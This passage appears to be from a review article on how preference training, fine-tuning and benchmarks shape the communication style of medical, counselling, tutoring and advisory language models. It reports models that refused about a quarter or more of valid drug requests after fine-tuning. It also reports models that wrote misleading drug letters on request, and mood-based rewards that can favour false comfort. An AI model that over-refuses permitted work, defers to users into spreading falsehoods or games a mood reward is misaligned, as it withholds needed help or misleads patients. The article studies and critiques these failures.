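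In Liu and colleagues' infertility study, DPO made the model much worse. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu to train OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3. For each patient, the model had to explain its reasoning, write a diagnosis and recommend treatment. After SFT on most of the records, the researchers trained separate versions with DPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They tested all the versions on 821 other patients.

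| Training | Correct type of treatment | Diagnosis at least partly right | Diagnosis fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.8% | 87.5% | 16.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.5% | 89.4% | 20.3% |

DPO slightly improved the model's choice of treatment from a fixed set of options, but halved the share of its written diagnoses that were at least partly right. A second pass through the same preference data made the results worse, and the model then chose the right type of treatment only 12% of the time.

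One possible cause is that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Maiya and colleagues added a supervised term to discourage this. Anyone using DPO to adjust a medical model's tone should check its free-text answers as well as its multiple-choice scores, because in this study the first sign of damage appeared in the free text.

Liu and colleagues also asked two specialists, both of whom co-wrote the paper, to compare answers from the SFT and GRPO versions on 100 cases. A third answer gave the treatment plan from the patient's record, with an explanation that GPT-4o drafted and specialists edited. The specialists preferred the SFT answer 51.2% of the time, the GRPO answer 26.2% and the recorded plan 22.6%, even though GRPO had the better automatic scores.

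The paper calls this an "alignment paradox": training for correct answers may make a model's reasoning less convincing to doctors. The evidence for it is weak. GRPO's advantage in choosing treatments was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither were the differences in the specialists' ratings of reasoning and feasibility. The specialists also differed in how often they chose SFT when comparing only SFT and GRPO, with one choosing it 77.5% of the time and the other 54%.

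The specialists' feasibility ratings matter more for style. For the SFT model, plans averaged 4.23 out of 5 when they had exactly the recorded starting dose of a fertility drug and 4.19 when the dose was different. For GRPO, the averages were 4.07 and 4.10. A different dose isn't necessarily a bad one, and Liu and colleagues think the specialists judged each plan as a whole. But the result also fits the more worrying explanation that experts can rate a clear, confident plan highly whether or not its details are right.

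### Refusing an illogical request

In medicine, a model that defers too readily to its users can spread false information. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 drugs that have both a brand and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. They asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and people should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense because the two are the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names.

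GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, with 21 refusals. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

Changing the prompt helped the stronger models most. When told they could refuse, GPT-4 refused for 32 of the 50 drugs and GPT-4o for 31. When also told to recall how the two drugs were related, each refused for 47 and correctly explained why. With the same combined prompt, Llama 3 8B refused for 33 but didn't point out that the two drugs were the same.

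The researchers then used SFT to make refusal the default. They collected 300 refusals that larger models had written under the combined prompt and trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B to give the same answers without that prompt. The next test used 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

| Model | Refused | Refused for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original | 12% | 5% |
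| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 99% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues report similar improvements for singers, writers and places with two names. This is better evidence of transfer than most studies of style provide, because the training examples were all about medicines. But every test used the same kind of mistake, in which the user treats two names for one thing as two different things. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would be equally firm with someone who feels fine and so insists that ten paracetamol tablets are safe.

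The fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 valid requests, half based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. They conclude that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection and point out that the models explained their refusals. This conclusion is too generous, even allowing for the small sample, because an assistant that refuses a quarter or more of valid requests could fail to pass on a real warning about a drug.

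Fine-tuning did less harm to general ability. Scores on ten tests, including US medical licensing exams, hardly changed, which shows that a developer can change how a model deals with users without a large loss of medical knowledge. The warmth training described earlier did make models less accurate on medical exam questions, but the two experiments used different models and data, so they don't show that firmness is safer than warmth.

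### Communication scores on health benchmarks

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for judging the answers, and a language model checks whether each answer meets them. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, puts the number of criteria at 48,562.

HealthBench groups its results by theme and by axis. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that one theme covers whether the model notices missing details and asks for them, and another covers whether it adapts its language to a layperson or a professional. Each grading criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Communication quality covers clarity, vocabulary and technical depth, and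 context awareness includes asking for clarification when necessary. The axes are the better guide to style, because a score for the theme of adapting language can also depend on whether the medical facts were right.

Context awareness seems to be a common weakness. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, models scored lowest on this axis, averaging 0.379. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces small medical models for local devices, found that context awareness and instruction following were their two weakest axes on HealthBench's hardest conversations. Its 4-billion-parameter model did better on the theme of adapting language, scoring 79.3 on the standard conversations and 55.3 on the hard ones. *MedPsy* used a different model as judge, so its scores aren't comparable with other studies' scores. ALFA's training in how to ask clinical questions addresses part of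 the weakness in context awareness.

A model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it communicates. *JHealthBench-L* compared the models' ranking on each axis with their ranking by overall score, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.71 to 0.78 for the axes that test knowledge but only 0.33 for communication. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.33 means the two scores agree on which of two models is better only about two thirds of the time. Someone choosing an assistant for patients should therefore check the communication score separately.

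Newer models don't always do better in conversations about mental health. On *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a subset of HealthBench, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 and the newer Kimi K3 scored 0.568. These overall scores include accuracy, so they can't show whether the models' style changed.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) measures style more directly. It scores whole conversations, averaging 6.5 turns, partly on whether the model adapts its tone and the length of its answers to the situation. GPT-5.5 scored highest for conversational quality, at 4.69, and none of its conversations were rated below "Good". GPT-5.4 scored 4.56, Gemini 3 Flash 4.49 and the weakest model 3.16. Common faults included disclaimers, sympathetic openings and lists that the situation didn't call for. Even some of the strongest models asked several questions at once or kept repeating details of crisis services.

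The best models score so close to the top of this scale that it no longer separates them well. Gemini 3 Flash scored high on conversational quality but only modestly on helpfulness, so a pleasant conversation doesn't guarantee that the patient gets what they need.

OpenAI makes the strongest claims about a current product. It asked physicians to answer health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including communication, and found that it less often failed to ask for context it needed.

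This is a company's test of its own product, and physicians' feedback had already influenced how the model answers. The comparison may also favour chatbots because doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, which OpenAI acknowledged when it reported similar results for earlier models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A doctor who explains things well in person might write a short, dry reply.

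None of these studies gave patients the same medical facts in different styles and measured what they did next. The four paracetamol answers would make that experiment fairly simple, because they all contain the same advice. Researchers could show each participant one answer, then ask how long to wait before taking more and what to do after taking nine tablets in 24 hours. They should also ask how reassured people felt, because an answer that reassures someone who has taken nine tablets could do harm if it makes them less likely to ring a doctor.

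## Style control in counselling, teaching, law and finance

Reassurance can also get in the way of help in counselling. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are considering a change, such as drinking less. When a client defends the habit, the counsellor should show that they have understood, leave the choice to the client and keep the possibility of change in the conversation. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes. A counsellor can capitulate by dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable, or confront the client by arguing, warning or giving unrequested advice.

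Ordinary preference data could teach a model either to confront resistant clients or to give in to them, because people may like both complete advice and answers that agree with them. Chen and colleagues sampled replies to resistant clients by Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that confrontation was the more common failure. The models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of replies and gave in in 3% to 8.5%.

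### Keeping to a support strategy

People who give emotional support use strategies such as reflecting feelings, offering a different perspective or planning together. In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) tested whether a model still follows an assigned strategy when the conversation is long. They cut real support conversations at a random point between the 5th and 23rd turn and told a model to write the next reply using one of 15 strategies. A classifier then identified the strategy in the reply.

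| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy in an ordinary system prompt | 14.4% | 59.4% |
| Rearranged prompt | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 93.3% | 94.0% |

The rearranged prompt moves all but the latest message to the start of the system prompt, which puts the strategy closer to the reply. For Llama 2, this change alone produced most of the improvement. Madani and colleagues then used the rearranged prompt to generate replies with a larger Llama 2, and fine-tuned the smaller models to write similar replies when given the ordinary prompt.

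They also measured how much attention the reply's tokens gave to the tokens describing the strategy, averaged over all layers and heads. For Llama 2, this average correlated at 0.94 with how often the model used the right strategy. This correlation fits their hypothesis that a long conversation draws attention away from the instruction, but doesn't prove it.

The classifier learned from the same generated replies as the fine-tuned models, so it may recognise their phrasing especially well. As a separate check, two annotators compared 150 pairs of replies from versions of Llama 2 on strategy and on how natural and coherent they were. The fine-tuned version won 79.4% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the fine-tuned Llama 2 to the original in 74.1% of comparisons and the fine-tuned Llama 3 in 50.8%, with many ties.

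None of these ratings measured whether the strategy helped the person. The models also wrote only one reply per conversation, so the test doesn't show whether they could follow a strategy throughout a long conversation.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to be more empathetic. DeepSeek-V3 played a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 updated the user's mood score $e$, from 0 to 100, and continued the conversation for up to ten turns. The reward was $e_T/100$, where $e_T$ is the final mood score.

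The best version, which reasoned before each reply, raised the average final mood score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Other abilities changed little. Accuracy went from 77.8% to 76.6% in maths, from 26.7% to 28.0% in coding and from 70.4% to 68.6% in instruction-following.

The mood scores come from simulated users, not from clients or counsellors, and by default the same model played the user in training and testing. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on stricter, more reserved users, it scored 59.6. Training with the stricter users produced lower scores on both tests.

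A reward based on mood also doesn't separate honest comfort from false comfort. The maths and coding tests wouldn't detect false comfort, and the empathy reward in the warmth dispute lowered factual accuracy and honesty.

### Learning from counselling preferences

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, judged answers by professional principles instead of a user's mood. They collected about 26,000 messages from people seeking help and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one. GPT-4o scored the answers on seven principles, including empathy, clarity, safety and whether the answer encouraged people to reflect and make their own decisions. The researchers used pairs of answers at least one point apart on a five-point scale as training data.

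They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO in rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each message, and a reward model trained on the counselling pairs picked the best and worst for the next round of training. GPT-4o compared Llama's answers with its own, and the table shows how often it preferred Llama's.

| Llama 3.1 8B | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
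| Original | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO in rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Two psychotherapists separately compared 200 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and the best Llama model. They also preferred Llama's answers overall, with and without the length limit, but found them less clear without it. Their choices matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases.

This is stronger evidence than a model judge alone, but it covers only single answers to opening messages. In one of the paper's examples, a client describes growing fears of being poisoned and suspects something more than anxiety. Llama's answer is warm and asks about other symptoms, but neither that answer nor GPT-4o's suggests a medical assessment. Zhang and colleagues intend the answers as drafts for therapists to review.

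### Training against confrontation

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train a model against capitulation and, separately, against confrontation. Each training pair contained a good reply to a resistant client and one of the model's own failed replies. Another model then compared the trained model's replies with the original's. It judged separately which reply kept better to the client's goal and which showed more respect for the client's position. A score of 50% means no change.

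| Qwen3-8B version | Keeps to the goal | Respects the client |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, no training | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| DPO against both | 42% | 58% |

Training against capitulation changed little, probably because the model already rarely capitulated. Training against confrontation made all three models less persistent, but only two became more respectful. In one example, a client argues that five or six beers are fine when spread over an evening. The original Qwen3-8B points out that this can still be binge drinking, while the trained version calls the client's argument a good point.

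Chen and colleagues blame preference optimisation for the loss of persistence, because the written instruction produced more respect and reduced persistence less. Their results support this only weakly. The margins of error for persistence overlap (37% to 53% for the instruction, 35% to 45% for DPO), and SFT on good replies, which uses no preferences, lowered persistence the most. The written instruction was still clearly the best way to make the model more respectful.

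Three people with counselling training checked a sample of the judge's ratings. They agreed poorly with one another on persistence (average kappa 0.13) and somewhat better on respect (0.42). In direct comparisons, their majority choice matched the judge's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on respect.

Less persistence isn't always worse. When a model scored real sessions, the ones that experts considered poor averaged 1.95 out of 3 for persistence, while the good ones averaged 1.66. The gap in respect was much larger, with poor sessions averaging 0.49 and good ones 1.56.

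### When empathy replaces an answer

A warm reply can also fail by leaving out the help someone asked for. Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. In their example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A reply that only tells them to take their time and lean on friends doesn't answer the question.

Raters use a deletion test to measure whether support has displaced practical advice. They mentally remove every sentence that only offers support, then score what remains from 0 to 3. A score of 2 means the remaining answer is noticeably thin, and 3 means almost nothing is left. The advice counts as displaced if the average score is at least 2, so a warm answer passes if it also contains the practical steps.

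The two researchers rated 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one. In 130 of the 230 scenarios, a good answer had to deal with a practical obstacle, and in half of those the user was also distressed. The strongest models had much lower displacement rates on these scenarios. The rate was 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.0% for GPT-4o and 37.7% for Llama 3 8B.

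Another 35 scenarios called only for empathy, and models failed these by offering unwanted solutions. DeepSeek-V3, which had a displacement rate of 0% on the practical scenarios, did this 22.9% of the time, and Mistral 7B did it 41.9% of the time. Making a model warmer in every conversation could reduce unwanted solutions in the empathy scenarios but increase displacement in the practical ones.

Two independent raters scored 191 of the answers and agreed closely with the researchers about displacement, with a weighted kappa of 0.82. Model judges agreed less closely with those raters, at 0.49. Ariel and Laban also show that a test for sycophancy would miss much of the displacement. Of 80 answers that people rated for both faults, 28 were sycophantic, six were displaced, and three were both.

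A further experiment used model judges to score OLMo-2 7B, which has public versions from each stage of training. When a user was distressed and faced a practical obstacle, the displacement rate was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but fell to 13.8% after DPO. Preference training can therefore also reduce empty reassurance.

### Teaching without giving the answer

A tutor should often withhold the answer so that the student can work it out. But a student who wants to finish their homework may prefer the full solution, and a general rater may also judge it more helpful. Preference data for teaching therefore has to favour a useful hint over a complete answer.

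*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attempts to train models this way. Sonkar and colleagues used preferences between tutoring behaviours. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and separately Scarlatos and colleagues, used teaching rubrics and simulated students to try to improve learning. A simulated student can help detect whether a tutor gives away the answer, but not whether a real student will remember the method a week later.

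In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues studied tutors' manner in online maths conversations between students and 21 human tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors together to model an average tutor. Then they paired each real tutor's reply with the average model's reply at the same point in the conversation, marking the real tutor's reply as preferred.

The next step keeps the weights fixed and learns one steering vector for all the tutors and a separate strength for each tutor. The model multiplies the vector by the tutor's strength and adds the result to its activations. Training uses the DPO loss, with the unsteered model as the reference, to make the real tutor's reply more probable relative to the average one.

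In the middle of conversations, where most of the teaching takes place, a model judge rated the steered replies closer to the real tutor's style 58.7% of the time. A measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.385 to 0.426. In the opening turns, this similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321, perhaps because steering exaggerated the style of simple greetings.

Lee and colleagues interpret the strengths as a scale from encouraging tutors who explain each step to brief ones who focus on finishing the task. But the strengths must all be positive and average 1, and their reported spread implies that a typical tutor's strength was within about 10% of that average. The shared vector is therefore applied in the same direction and at nearly the same strength for a chatty tutor as for a terse one. Much of the improvement may come from this vector making replies more like those of human tutors in general.

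The method also treats every real tutor's reply as the preferred one, even when the explanation is confusing. In one example, a student working out 13 ÷ 2 mistakenly suggests 12 ÷ 2, and the steered model answers "Yes" with a thumbs-up. The researchers used no human raters and measured only tutoring behaviour, not what students learned. The preference data also favoured replies that resembled a particular tutor's, whether or not that tutor withheld the answer.

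### Finance and law

A financial adviser should tell clients when an investment doesn't suit them, but clients may prefer an adviser who is pleasant to talk to. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested two adviser personalities with 31 participants. They set the personality by prompting Llama 3.1 8B, without training it. Participants played investors with assigned needs, discussed four shares with each adviser and ranked the shares.

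People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (5.46 versus 4.89 out of 7). But their rankings matched a financial expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted adviser (an average correlation of 0.12 versus 0.26). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice.

The gap in correlation between the advisers is small for a ranking of only four shares. Swapping two neighbouring shares in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which is more than that gap. With only 31 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract also reports greater satisfaction with the extroverted adviser, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

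The two advisers differed in more than extroversion, because the conscientious one was also told to be less agreeable and more neurotic. Understanding the client seems to have mattered more than personality. The correlation with the expert was 0.24 when the extroverted adviser had correctly identified most of the client's preferences, and −0.29 otherwise.

A legal adviser has to be firm about a deadline but hedge about how a court might rule, while an anxious client may prefer a confident promise. In Ariel and Laban's benchmark, the displacement rate was 2.8% in legal advice, 3.8% in finance and 20.1% in education. They tested the models without a system prompt or added training, so these rates don't show the effect of training a legal assistant to be firmer or more cautious. The scenarios also differed between fields, and the deletion test doesn't check whether the advice is correct.

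### Carrying a style into another field

Models can partly learn to judge counselling replies from general training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, the general preference dataset, and it matched GPT-4o's preferences on 81.7% of counselling pairs. Adding counselling data raised this to 97.5%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 88.2% with only a prompt. The two psychotherapists agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5% of the time on a different sample, so some of the gain from counselling data may come from learning preferences specific to GPT-4o.

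Training on informal support doesn't fully replace counselling data or a larger model. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO on feedback from online communities and tested on CounselBench's counselling questions. GPT-4.1, as judge, rated it 0.26 points below Llama 3.3 70B for overall quality and 0.74 points below for specificity.

Wang and colleagues found transfer in the other direction, from emotional support to everyday conversation. Their trained model's score in small talk, again with simulated users, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a smaller gain than on emotional support. None of these experiments took a style trained for counselling and tested it in teaching, law or finance.

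Unwanted changes can also carry over to new topics. Chen and colleagues tested their models on counselling topics absent from training, and the models trained to be less confrontational became less persistent on these topics in all nine training runs.
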